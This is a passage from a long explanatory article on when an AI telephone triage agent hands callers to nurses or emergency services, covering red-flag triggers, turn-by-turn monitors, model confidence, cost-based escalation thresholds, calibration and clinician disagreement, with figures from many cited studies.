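Besides pauses and breathlessness, a nurse may notice slurred speech, or a child who is crying in the background or worryingly silent. A transcript loses most of this, and an accurate one can lose more than a poor one. If a man having a stroke slurs "I feel fine" and the software transcribes it correctly, a nurse reading the transcript sees no sign of the slurring, which garbled text might have revealed.

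It is hard to prove from the studies above that hearing these things improves triage, though it seems obvious that it should. Human triage by telephone can be poor even when staff hear every word. Derkx and colleagues found that staff at Dutch out-of-hours centres asked only 21% of the obligatory questions on average, reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The study shows that listening does not make up for unasked questions. It cannot show how much a nurse gains from hearing a sick person breathe, because the callers were actors with moderate or low-urgency cases, whose voices could not reveal a real illness.

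*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on the Bean and Ramaswamy studies, argues that human clinicians still have the advantage in real triage. That may well be right, but neither study separately measured how much hearing the caller's voice contributes. A service could measure this with its own recordings by having some nurses triage from the audio and others from transcripts of the same calls, then comparing their decisions with what happened to the patients. Until then, it should at least let the nurse play back the caller's reply to any red-flag question.

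## What should trigger an escalation

An agent cannot detect every false answer, but it can recognise many situations in which it should stop relying on the answers it has recorded. A trigger is an answer, event or score that causes an escalation or an emergency exit. Each trigger needs a specified action, because detecting danger helps little if the service then puts the caller in the wrong queue.

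### Three ways out of the interview

When a trigger occurs, the agent has three options: an emergency exit, an immediate transfer or a nurse callback. In an immediate transfer, it keeps the caller on the line and connects them to a nurse. In a nurse callback, it tells the caller that a nurse will ring within a stated time, such as an hour, and then ends the call.

Suppose a 58-year-old man reports heavy pressure in his chest and says he is sweating. The agent should connect him to the emergency service at once, and a nurse can read the record afterwards. A nurse cannot take an ECG or open a blocked artery by telephone, so she would send an ambulance whatever else he told her. If he waits eight minutes in her queue, the ambulance leaves eight minutes later. During that time more of his heart muscle may die, or his heart could stop with nobody there to notice.

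Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack, and unnecessary ambulances can delay help for someone else. Clinicians can reduce the number of unnecessary ambulances by defining the red flag more narrowly. Making callers queue for a nurse is a poor remedy because it delays help for real heart attacks as much as for false alarms. Where nurses answer within seconds, a nurse could reasonably join the call, provided an ambulance has already been requested.

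A callback is the weakest option, because the patient may get worse or fail to answer. When clinicians rang users of the mental-health chatbot Sona, they reached fewer than half of them. A callback is therefore suitable only when the caller has clearly answered "no" to every red-flag question. The agent should check the phone number, tell the caller which changes mean they should not wait for the call, and alert a person if the nurse cannot get through.

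### The triggers

Triggers can come from the answers, the protocol, the patient, the caller or the telephone line. The actions in this table are judgements that a service would adapt to its own staffing.

| Source | Trigger | Example | Action | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Life-threatening red flag | "His lips have gone blue." | Emergency exit | The caller denies it or uses unexpected words |
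| Answers | Red-flag question still unknown after one repeat | "I couldn't see if there was blood." | Immediate transfer | The software records a "no" |
| Answers | Contradiction | "No pain", then "when the pain gets bad" | One neutral question, then immediate transfer | The later answer overwrites the earlier one |
| Protocol | No match | "My legs feel like someone else's." | Immediate transfer | The agent opens the nearest title anyway |
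| Protocol | Several complaints | Fever, headache and a new rash | Immediate transfer | The agent follows only one of them |
| Protocol | No positive answer at the end | "No" to everything from someone who feels very ill | Immediate transfer | The software treats the result as reassuring |
| Patient | Ordinary rules are unsafe | A three-week-old baby with a fever | Immediate transfer, unless a red flag calls for an exit | The agent never learns the relevant fact |
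| Caller | Distress or strong worry | A parent who rates her worry 5 out of 5 | Immediate transfer | Short, flat answers hide it |
| Caller | Request for a person | "Can I just talk to a nurse?" | Immediate transfer, or a callback if the caller prefers it and has no red flags | The agent persuades the caller to carry on |
| Line | Dropped call or fault | Silence halfway through an answer | Ring back at once, then bring in a nurse | The software logs the call as finished |

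#### Unknown and contradictory answers

If an answer is still unknown after the agent has reworded the question once, the agent normally transfers the patient to a nurse. But if the question is whether the patient is breathing normally, even a short transfer may take too long. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a remote patient monitoring agent whose tie-breaker is to choose "emergency" when immediate danger is uncertain but possible. In one illustrative case, it did so for a patient with a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59, although most of the human reviewers had chosen to keep monitoring. Both independent adjudicators agreed with the agent.

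A single selected case shows how the rule works but not how often it is right. On a nurse line, applying it to every unknown answer would send ambulances to people only because they had not looked at their vomit. The rule makes more sense for the few questions about breathing and consciousness.

Contradictions in a caller's answers matter when the two versions lead to different dispositions. If a caller says the vomiting began on Sunday and later says Monday, the agent needs to resolve this only if the change moves the patient across the 48-hour threshold. A nurse's time is better spent on a caller who has both denied and mentioned chest pain.

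#### Gaps in the protocols

Software that searches for the protocol closest in meaning to the caller's complaint will always find one, however poor the match. The designer therefore has to include "none of these" as a possible result and send callers who get that result to a nurse.

Running a separate protocol for each complaint works only if the complaints are unrelated. Fever, headache and a new rash could all come from meningitis, and three separate protocols might each miss the combination. The agent should escalate to a nurse whenever several symptoms could come from one illness.

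A caller who answers "no" to every question in a Schmitt-Thompson protocol should also go to a nurse, for the same reasons as with ALLMTS. The sample vomiting protocol is an exception because its last line is designed to assign home care when every answer is "no".

#### Patients who need different rules

Protocols for the general public can be unsafe for patients whose illnesses progress faster or have fewer warning signs. Fever may be the only early sign of a serious infection in a newborn or in someone having chemotherapy. Upper abdominal pain late in pregnancy can come from dangerously high blood pressure, and a sore calf after a hip operation may come from a blood clot. The agent should ask about facts such as age, pregnancy, current treatment and recent surgery before it opens a protocol, because otherwise it may work through the wrong questions.

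Cancer immunotherapy stimulates the immune system, which can then inflame healthy organs, so diarrhoea or breathlessness may be much more serious than usual in patients receiving it. Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, tested Qwen2-7B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, on 54 written cases in Mandarin. It recognised 71.1% of red flags, and its escalation sensitivity was 77.1%. On the 16 high-risk cases of immune side effects, those figures fell to 62.5% and 56.2%, and 31.2% of its replies gave unsafe reassurance.

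Six larger models recognised between 86.7% and 97.8% of the red flags, with GPT-5.5 among the best, so the choice of model matters. The patient's background also matters. In 40 further cases, telling Qwen2-7B about the risks in the patient's pathology results raised its agreement with the experts from 52.5% to 70%, but it still under-triaged a quarter of the cases.

Repeat callers belong in this group too. The software should match calls by patient as well as by telephone number, because a husband may ring in the morning and his wife may ring about the same patient at night.

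#### Worry and distress

A caller's worry gives some indication of how ill the patient is. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, asked people ringing a Copenhagen helpline to rate their worry from 1 to 5 while they waited. For 581 of the 11,338 callers in the analysis, the patient was admitted to hospital within 48 hours and stayed at least a day. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the odds of admission were about three times as high for a rating of 5 as for a rating of 1 (odds ratio 3.1, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.0).

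Even so, only 170 of the 1,500 calls from the most worried callers (11.3%) led to an admission, and 411 of the 581 admissions followed calls with lower worry ratings. Strong worry is a good reason to escalate to a nurse, but an agent should not decide against escalating just because the caller is only mildly worried. The study did not measure how well worry would work as a screening test, and two thirds of callers declined to take part.

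*Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations* reports a randomised trial at the Danish service in which call handlers saw the caller's worry rating in about half of 11,413 calls. They sent a similar share of callers to a face-to-face consultation whether or not they saw it, and the trial found that call handlers did not use the rating systematically. An agent can use it consistently by transferring every caller who gives a 5.

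An automatic rule might also be fairer. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* reports that parents with a foreign accent often gave high ratings, and that call handlers often ignored or interrupted them. Having parents enter the rating on the keypad would prevent the software from mishearing it.

Distress is harder to detect when the caller does not put it into words. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied frustration in recorded calls from an automated agent to eye patients in *Does the Voice Matter?* Most of the researchers work for Ufonia, which makes Dora. About 59% of the patients' replies were only one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same reply, "Some of the time", but the people labelling the recordings judged one patient frustrated and the other not.

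A set of 30 calls contained 39 frustrated one-word replies. Five language models that read only the transcript each flagged three or four of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 when it was given the audio and told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, but only 4 with a more general instruction. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse overall with audio than with text, so a service cannot assume that adding audio will help. The researchers selected calls likely to contain frustration, and frustration differs from fear or pain. Still, the results make it risky to rely on a transcript to detect distress.

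#### Requests for a person, and silence

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a clinic study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, lists a patient's request to end the session as one reason for the supervising doctor to step in. An agent should likewise accept a request for a nurse without making the caller finish the interview. If there is a wait, it can offer to continue the questions while the caller keeps their place in the queue.

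Some callers may learn to say "nurse" to skip the questions, though a little evidence suggests that few would. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues mention a similar study in which fewer than 4% of callers used an emergency button that let them bypass the queue. More people might ask for a nurse when the alternative is a machine, so a service would have to measure how often its own callers do this.

Silence needs a different response on the telephone than in a text service. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes an assistant for discharged patients that treats an empty message as invalid and ends the session. On a nurse line, silence could mean the caller has collapsed. The agent should ask whether they are still there, ring back if the line has dropped, and then bring in a nurse, who can send help to the confirmed address.

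Because an agent that has crashed cannot escalate the call, the telephone system should check separately that the agent is still responding and connect the caller to a person if it is not.

### Three callers with vomiting

The sample vomiting protocol can lead to all three actions. In the first call, a woman says that her husband has been vomiting since this morning. When the agent asks whether he is hard to wake, she says, "I keep shaking him and he just mumbles." Her answer counts as a "yes" in group 1, so the agent uses the emergency exit without asking about blood or urine.

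A student calls and says he has vomited four times since last night. He is alert and has not fainted. When the agent asks about blood, he says the vomit was red but he had eaten beetroot soup. The agent rewords the question once, asking whether anything red or dark came up after the soup had gone. He isn't sure. He passed urine an hour ago and sounds cheerful, but group 2 is still unknown, so the agent transfers him immediately, and the nurse can start with the question about blood.

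In the final example, a 52-year-old woman has been vomiting for 14 hours. She is alert, has not fainted, has seen no blood and passed urine at lunchtime. Every answer is a clear "no", and the protocol assigns care at home. She then asks for a nurse's advice about whether to take tonight's blood pressure tablets. She is happy to wait, so the agent arranges a callback within an hour, before her next dose is due. It tells her to call an ambulance if she faints and not to wait for the nurse if she sees blood. If she had already called that morning, or had rated her worry at 5, the agent would have transferred her at once.

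### When a prescription call turns clinical

Some patients who need triage call for another reason. Suppose a woman asks for a new reliever inhaler a week after collecting her last one, and speaks only two or three words at a time. Using up an inhaler that quickly can mean that her asthma is getting out of control. Software that classifies the call only once, at the start, would order the inhaler and end the call without alerting a nurse.

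The agent could ask two fixed questions on every refill call: whether the patient feels unwell now, and whether they have missed any doses. Missed doses matter because running out of insulin or epilepsy tablets can be dangerous before any symptoms appear. If either answer is worrying, the agent should stop handling the refill and ask the life-threat questions. It should still pass on the refill request, because otherwise the patient may not get their medicine.

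Fixed questions will not catch everything, so some companies run a separate monitor alongside the agent. Infinitus' *Introducing Clinical Escalations* argues that the usual recorded message, which tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, leaves patients to triage themselves. The company says its monitor scores every turn of a conversation from Level 1 to Level 5, using a Schmitt-Thompson index for prioritising calls and considering everything said so far. Once the score reaches the highest level, it stays there. Depending on the customer's settings, the system can respond to a high score by prompting the caller to dial 911, transferring the call or adding the patient to a nurse's queue.

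Companies report that few calls need escalation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a set of healthcare voice agents called Polaris 4, claims that 0.77% of connected calls in August 2025 needed it. That figure combines immediate transfers (0.26% of calls) with reviews within 24 hours. Waiting a day may be acceptable for a question about a vitamin, but rarely for a new symptom.

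The same account gives an escalation error rate of 0.07%. If this is also a share of all calls, there were 7 errors and 77 escalations per 10,000 calls. If all seven errors were missed escalations, the system would have missed about one in twelve of the calls that needed escalation. Most calls are routine, so an error rate based on all calls can make a detector look more accurate than it is.

### How well each method detects danger

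#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule escalates the call whenever the caller gives a specified answer. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* describes an assistant with hard-coded rules that refer patients to a clinician for signs such as chest pain and severe bleeding. The language model cannot overrule these rules. A nurse line should use the same kind of rule, but refer callers with chest pain to the ambulance service.

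Fixed rules have the best evidence when they are applied to answers to the agent's own questions. Dora, for example, has high sensitivity, though its rules cover only five eye symptoms. Searching free speech for danger words is cruder, because a search for "chest pain" would flag "my brother had chest pain last year" but miss "there's an elephant sitting on me".

Suicide is another strong case for a fixed rule. If a caller answers "yes" when asked about it, the agent should keep them on the line for a nurse. Mount Sinai reports that in the test of ChatGPT Health, crisis alerts appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for those who described how they would harm themselves.

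#### Turn-by-turn monitors

A monitor can catch danger that no question has covered, but only if its score changes when the caller reveals something new. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with emergency department conversations. Six models assigned an urgency level at five points in each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect.

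With a complete patient record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse with conversations, and giving them more of the conversation did not significantly help. Deleting the opening complaint changed their scores, but deleting later turns had little effect. On 50 conversations where the models and three clinicians could choose when to decide, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295.

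Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could still identify red flags from the later turns. In the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags per case at the most urgent level and 1.8 at the least urgent. They seem to have detected the danger signs but given them too little weight when assigning urgency. Most of the conversations were machine-written, so the size of the problem on real calls is uncertain. But a monitor would probably be safer if the model only listed the red flags and a fixed rule determined the action.

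Keeping the score at the highest level it has reached, as Infinitus says its monitor does, prevents later small talk from cancelling an earlier mention of chest pain, but it also makes false alarms permanent. If a monitor has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each turn, about 14% of harmless 30-turn calls will trigger at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰).

Infinitus (2026) claims in its product announcement that the monitor has missed no emergencies in real-world use. The company does not say how many emergencies there were, or whether it followed up the callers the monitor did not flag. A monitor that misses a quarter of emergencies would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Infinitus also describes a target of at least 95% sensitivity for the most urgent cases, which would allow one miss in twenty.

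#### The model's own confidence

The simplest trigger is to ask the model how sure it is and call a nurse when its confidence is low, but a model can remain fairly confident when most of its answers are wrong. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 medical exam questions in *When Confidence Fails*. GPT-5's average confidence was 81% at first, close to its accuracy of 83%. The researchers then replaced the correct answer to each question with an option saying that there was too little information. GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 69%. The other four models chose it between 16% and 38% of the time.

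This test probably exaggerates the problem. The questions still contained all the clinical facts, so a model that could work out the missing answer had some grounds for rejecting "insufficient information". But in a different test, warning the models that details might be missing hardly changed their confidence either.

Zhu and colleagues provide evidence closer to triage by looking at severe errors, in which a model placed a patient from one of the two most urgent levels in one of the two least urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident when making them as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when making severe errors, so confidence may be becoming more useful in newer models. However, the averages don't show how many of these errors a confidence trigger would catch.

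*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system of medical agents whose confidence was higher when it requested human help. The developers think the system was recognising high-stakes cases. If they are right, a trigger based on low confidence would tend to leave those cases with the software.

Confidence also cannot reveal a fact that the caller doesn't know. A model can be 99% sure, and correct, that the daughter said "no" when asked about fainting, even though she slept through the faint. Confidence is more useful for deciding whether the agent understood a reply, as when Dora asks a patient to repeat something. A service can escalate to a nurse when confidence is low, but it should never use high confidence to override another trigger.

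## How to set the threshold

Fixed triggers escalate callers who report a red flag or leave an important question unanswered. For everyone else, an agent that estimates risk needs a threshold above which it must escalate. Whether a 3% chance of serious illness is low enough to leave someone at home depends on how much worse it is to miss the illness than to send a well person to a nurse.

### The basic rule

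Let *p* be the probability that a caller has a serious illness. C_over is the cost of a needless escalation, which is mostly the nurse's time, and C_miss is the cost of a missed case. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_over, because the escalation is needless only if the caller is well. Not escalating has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The agent should escalate when not escalating would cost more, which happens when

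*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

If a missed case is 200 times as bad as a needless escalation, the agent should escalate when a caller's chance of serious illness is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. A caller with a 3% chance is at about six times the threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer published a rule of this kind in 1975 for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In triage, *B* corresponds to C_miss and *H* to C_over. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that the same reasoning covers referral to a higher level of care, which is close to an agent bringing in a nurse.

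The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative harms that a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a nurse line with a 5% threshold is treating a missed emergency as only 19 times as bad as ten wasted minutes, a ratio few services would state publicly.

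A 0.5% escalation threshold is strict. If 2% of callers need emergency care, the average caller starts above the threshold, so the agent can keep a call only if the interview lowers that caller's estimated risk to a quarter of the average.

### What the rule assumes

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of callers given a 2% risk turn out to be seriously ill. It also requires a common scale for the nurse's minutes spent on unnecessary escalations and the lives lost when serious cases are missed. Finally, a nurse has to be available, because a caller gains little from being escalated if the wait is three hours.

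The 0.50% threshold also assumes that the nurse recognises the illness. If she recognises only 80% of serious cases, escalation prevents only 80% of the harm, and the threshold rises to 0.62% (1/161). That is a small change, so a service can set its threshold without knowing exactly how accurate its nurses are.

A needless ambulance is far worse than a needless conversation with a nurse, and *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* notes that over-triage can leave an area with less ambulance cover. If a needless ambulance is 20 times as bad as a needless nurse call and the harm at stake is the same, the threshold rises to about 9%. A service therefore needs one threshold for escalating to a nurse and another for the emergency exit.

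Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the probability and the costs must be independent, which they aren't if the same outcome is counted in both. Suppose a service defines *p* as the chance that the caller will die without care, and then reduces C_miss because only some sick patients die. The chance of death is then counted twice, which makes the threshold too high. It is safer to define *p* as the chance of having a condition that needs emergency care, and C_miss as the average harm of leaving that condition untreated.

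For diseases that doctors define by the event they want to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the disease as certain and set the threshold on the risk of the event. If a treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and prevents half the clots, it is worth giving when the risk of a clot exceeds 2%.

### A thousand calls

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 callers need emergency care and each escalation takes a nurse ten minutes. The table compares a hypothetical agent, at two settings, with a service that sends every caller to a nurse.

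| | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 99%, specificity 60% | Everyone escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies escalated | 19 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Emergencies missed | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| False alarms | 196 | 392 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.8% | 4.8% | 2% |
| Nurse time | 36 hours | 69 hours | 167 hours |

Per 1,000 calls, the second setting takes 33 more nurse-hours than the first and finds 0.8 more emergencies. Each extra emergency found means 245 more false alarms and about 41 more nurse-hours. The second, more cautious setting is slightly worse than the first if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, but better if it is 300 times as bad.

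Statisticians make this comparison with a measure called net benefit, which subtracts the false alarms from the cases found after weighting them by the odds at the threshold:

Net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of callers and *p*ₜ is the threshold. With a ratio of 200, the weight is 1/200. Per 1,000 calls, the first setting scores 19 − 196/200, or 18.0, the second scores 17.8, and escalating everyone scores 15.1. The first two scores are close enough that a service could reasonably choose either setting.

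The number of nurses available may determine the threshold instead. If the 1,000 calls arrive evenly over ten hours and four nurses are on duty, the first setting keeps them busy about 90% of the time. The second gives them 69 hours of work to do in 40. If they took callers in order, they would fall further behind all day, and the last caller would wait about seven hours. In a queue like that, a false alarm also delays care for the sick people behind it, so C_over is much more than ten minutes. A service with too few nurses should put the highest-risk callers first and count the time they wait as part of the agent's performance.

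*From Days to Minutes* shows how much the cost ratio matters. It compares fixed cut-offs with Sentinel, a remote monitoring agent that uses Claude Opus 4.6 to review blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home. The researchers used the majority view of three clinicians as the right answer.

| | Readings needing action within a day, found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 of 104 | 52 of 363 |
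| Fixed cut-offs | 102 of 104 | 148 of 363 |

The researchers conclude that Sentinel struck the best balance. But the cut-offs flagged ten more readings that needed action and raised 96 more false alarms, or 9.6 for each extra reading. Anyone who thinks missing one of these readings is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer the cut-offs.

The researchers would answer that large numbers of alerts contributed to the failure of earlier home-monitoring trials, because staff could not separate the important alerts from the rest. This is a fair point, and it means that C_over grows with the number of false alarms, since each one makes a nurse a little more likely to dismiss the next real case. At the more cautious setting in the 1,000-call example, the nurse would get about 20 well callers for every emergency.

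### How small checks add up

False alarms add up across separate checks, as they do over the turns of a long call. If an agent makes fifteen independent checks and each wrongly flags 2% of well callers, about 26% of them get at least one flag (1 − 0.98¹⁵). In the 1,000-call example, that would send 256 of the 980 well callers to a nurse.

The checks won't be fully independent. If each of the fifteen checks flags 2% of well callers, the total share flagged can range from 2%, if the same callers set off every check, to 30%, if no caller sets off more than one. A service can measure the actual share only by running all the checks together on real calls, because testing them one at a time does not show how much they overlap.

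If an agent escalates every patient who reports a red flag, few of those patients may have a serious problem. *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology in patients* (2009) describes 1,172 people who saw a clinician in Sydney about new low back pain and answered 25 red-flag questions. According to HealthDay, 80.4% had at least one red flag, while 11 people (0.9%) had a serious spinal problem. Referring everyone with a red flag would have meant about 940 referrals to find at most 11 serious cases. The clinicians evidently used their own judgement instead, but they identified only five of the 11.

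To flag no more than 10% of well callers across fifteen independent checks, a designer could give each check a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%. But the rates should differ, because some checks find much more illness than others. For each check, the designer should ask how many false alarms would disappear without it and how many sick callers only that check would find.

*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* did this with the rules for calling out the trauma team at a Swiss hospital. Dropping the rule that covered all car and truck passengers would have avoided 257 false alarms and added eight misses, or 32 false alarms avoided for each added miss. Making the rule on reduced consciousness stricter would have avoided only 28 false alarms and added nine misses. The passenger rule is the one to cut first, but whether to cut it at all depends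 on how many false alarms a service would accept to prevent one miss. A service that would accept 200 would keep both rules as they are.

### Calibrated probabilities

An agent can rank callers perfectly by risk and still be badly calibrated. If it underestimates every risk by half, the sickest callers still rank highest, but a caller with a true risk of 0.8% scores 0.4% and stays below the threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that any difference between the predicted and true probability lowers net benefit.

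To calibrate an agent, a service groups past calls by score, finds out how many callers in each group were seriously ill, and fits a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. The service has to follow up the callers the agent did not escalate, or it will record some sick callers as healthy. It also needs a lot of calls, because only about five of every 1,000 callers with a true risk of 0.5% are seriously ill.

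Calibrated probabilities are right on average for callers like those in the data, but they can still be wrong for particular groups of callers. An agent could underestimate risk in people over 80, overestimate it in people under 30 and still look perfectly calibrated overall.

The guarantee also stops holding when the mix of callers changes. Suppose the share of callers with serious illness doubles from 2% to 4% in a bad winter, while sick and well callers each report the same symptoms as before. A caller with a score of 0.4% now has a true risk of about 0.8%. A new language model or a reworded question can also make the scores inaccurate, so the service needs to recalibrate after each change.

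Any probability of urgency learned from a test set with a high share of urgent cases would be far too high for ordinary callers. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested Verily's symptom assistant on 772 synthetic cases, 53% of them urgent. When the assistant advised immediate care, the physicians' panel agreed 96% of the time. If the same error rates held on a nurse line where 2% of callers were urgent, that figure would fall to about 29%.

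### Learning to defer

The basic rule looks only at the caller's risk. Learning to defer also takes account of how well the nurse would do. During training, the software pays for its own mistakes when it decides, and for the nurse's mistakes plus the cost of her time when it hands over. It learns to hand over a call when

expected cost of the agent's decision > expected cost of the nurse's decision + cost of her time

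Suppose a caller has a 1% risk of a serious illness, and designers assign a loss of 200 units to a missed illness and 1 unit to the nurse's time. Leaving the caller at home has an expected loss of 2 units. If the nurse would miss one in five such illnesses, escalating has an expected loss of 0.4 + 1, or 1.4 units, so the agent should escalate. If the illness is one that she would miss 60% of the time by telephone, escalating has an expected loss of 2.2 units, and an agent that can only escalate or keep the call would keep it. The caller is no safer at home in the second case, so designers need to add a third option, which is to have someone examine the patient in person.

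With enough data, a well-trained system of this kind approaches the division of calls with the lowest average loss. It doesn't limit the number of missed emergencies, and it can allow a few more of them if that saves enough time elsewhere. It also relies on an estimate of nurses' accuracy, learned from the nurses who supplied the training data. That estimate could be wrong for new staff, for the same staff at four in the morning, or once the agent takes the easy calls and nurses hear only hard ones.

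The training data are hard to get because they must include, for each call, both what the nurse would have decided and what was actually wrong with the patient, even if the call never reached a nurse.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods produce a set of possible dispositions for each caller, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a service knows the right disposition for 999 past calls. For each call, the software scores how badly the model's output fitted that disposition, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. It takes the 950th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new caller, it keeps every disposition that scores at or below the cut-off. This set will contain the right disposition at least 95% of the time.

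If the set contains only "care at home", the agent can go ahead. If it contains both "care at home" and "seen today", a nurse should decide. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets, so nearly everyone goes to a nurse.

The 95% is an average over all callers, so it may not hold for emergencies or for the calls the agent keeps. If 2% of callers have an emergency, the sets could leave out the right disposition for every one of them and still include it for 98% of callers. If the agent keeps half the calls and all the errors are in that half, 10% of its decisions could be wrong.

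Part of the remedy is to set a separate cut-off using only past emergencies. The guarantee then applies to emergencies as a group, but a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 past emergencies, or about 5,000 calls if 2% of calls are emergencies.

The guarantee assumes that new calls are exchangeable with past ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. It does not hold during an epidemic, after a change of model, or once callers learn which answers get them an appointment. It also covers only agreement with the recorded dispositions, so if the people who labelled the past calls were wrong, the agent will reproduce their mistakes while still meeting the promised rate of agreement.

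### When clinicians disagree

Every method described so far requires knowing which callers were seriously ill or which disposition was right. Clinicians often disagree about this, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They may judge the patient's condition differently, or they may agree on the condition but disagree about how serious it must be before they act.

In *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how serious a nurse thinks a call is from how serious a call must be before she sends an ambulance urgently. At the emergency call centre in Venice, 21 nurses listened to 15 recorded calls and chose a priority code for each. As a reference, two experienced nurses rated how clearly each call needed an urgent response. A statistical model then estimated each nurse's perception of the calls and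 her threshold.

On the study's scale from 0 to 1, the experts' threshold is 0.5 by definition, so a threshold of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of illness. The nurses' average threshold was 0.53. Three nurses were slightly above 0.70, which means they tended to under-triage, and one was slightly below 0.30. These estimates are rough, with only 15 calls per nurse, but they seem to reflect everyday work, since nurses with higher thresholds had also given a larger share of their real calls a low-priority code in 2019 (rank correlation 0.58).

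Even after the model adjusted for differences in threshold, agreement between nurses was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.47. One call came from an 82-year-old woman with heart disease, an irregular heartbeat and pain all over. The experts rated the call 8 out of 10, but a third of the nurses would not have treated it as urgent. Vicovaro and colleagues suggest that her clear, loud voice may have reassured them, although hearing the patient usually helps a nurse.

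An agent that learns from nurses' past decisions will learn a blend of their thresholds that nobody chose. It would be better to have it learn how ill the patients were and to set the threshold separately.

The Sentinel study shows how much the choice of reference can change a result. Six clinicians graded home readings on a four-level scale, with three clinicians grading each reading. Pairs of clinicians agreed 59.7% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 42.8% of readings. Sentinel agreed with individual clinicians 62.1% of the time. When clinicians regraded readings, they matched their first grade about 76% of the time on average, and one matched it only 55% of the time. Individual clinicians called between 0.8% and 16% of readings emergencies.

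Sentinel's sensitivity for readings that needed action within a day was 88.5% when measured against the majority of the three clinicians and 80.0% against the most cautious of them. Its specificity rose from 85.7% to 92.0% against the most cautious clinician, because many of its false alarms under the majority standard were readings that one clinician had also been worried about.

The researchers also had two doctors review the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, the doctors classed none of the 17 as over-triage. This result is less convincing because the doctors could read Sentinel's reasoning while judging the readings. The 38 readings that Sentinel had rated too low received no such review. All six clinicians who supplied the reference grades were co-authors from the company that makes Sentinel.

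In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, nearly all the serious errors were in cases where the physicians disagreed. The assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%). It under-triaged 3 of the 312 cases where all the physicians agreed (1.0%) and 25 of the 94 where they didn't (27%). Publishing only the 1.0% would make the assistant look better than it is, because that figure excludes borderline callers, the ones a service most needs help with. But the panel may have been wrong in some of the 25 cases.

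One option is to use patients' outcomes, as Sexton and colleagues did for 98,946 English calls. This works well for illnesses that soon become obvious, but less well when good advice prevented a hospital admission.

A service should probably use patient outcomes for emergencies such as heart attacks and strokes, and a panel of clinicians for everything else. It should keep each clinician's vote as well as the majority decision. If one clinician in five would have sent the patient to hospital, she may just have a low threshold, so her vote doesn't imply a 20% chance of serious illness. But if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, her vote is still a good reason for a nurse to take the call.

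### Who should choose the cost ratio

No calculation can supply the ratio of 200. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how clinicians usually weigh these harms by intuition. They will treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. These intuitions vary between clinicians, as they did in Venice.

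Patients have a claim to choose the threshold, since they bear the harm of a missed illness. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a patient's preferences in their formula, so someone who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as those of the disease has twice the threshold of someone who minds them equally. This works when the decision affects only that patient, but on a nurse line most of the harm from a false alarm falls on other callers, and a patient choosing for himself would reasonably ask for a nurse every time.

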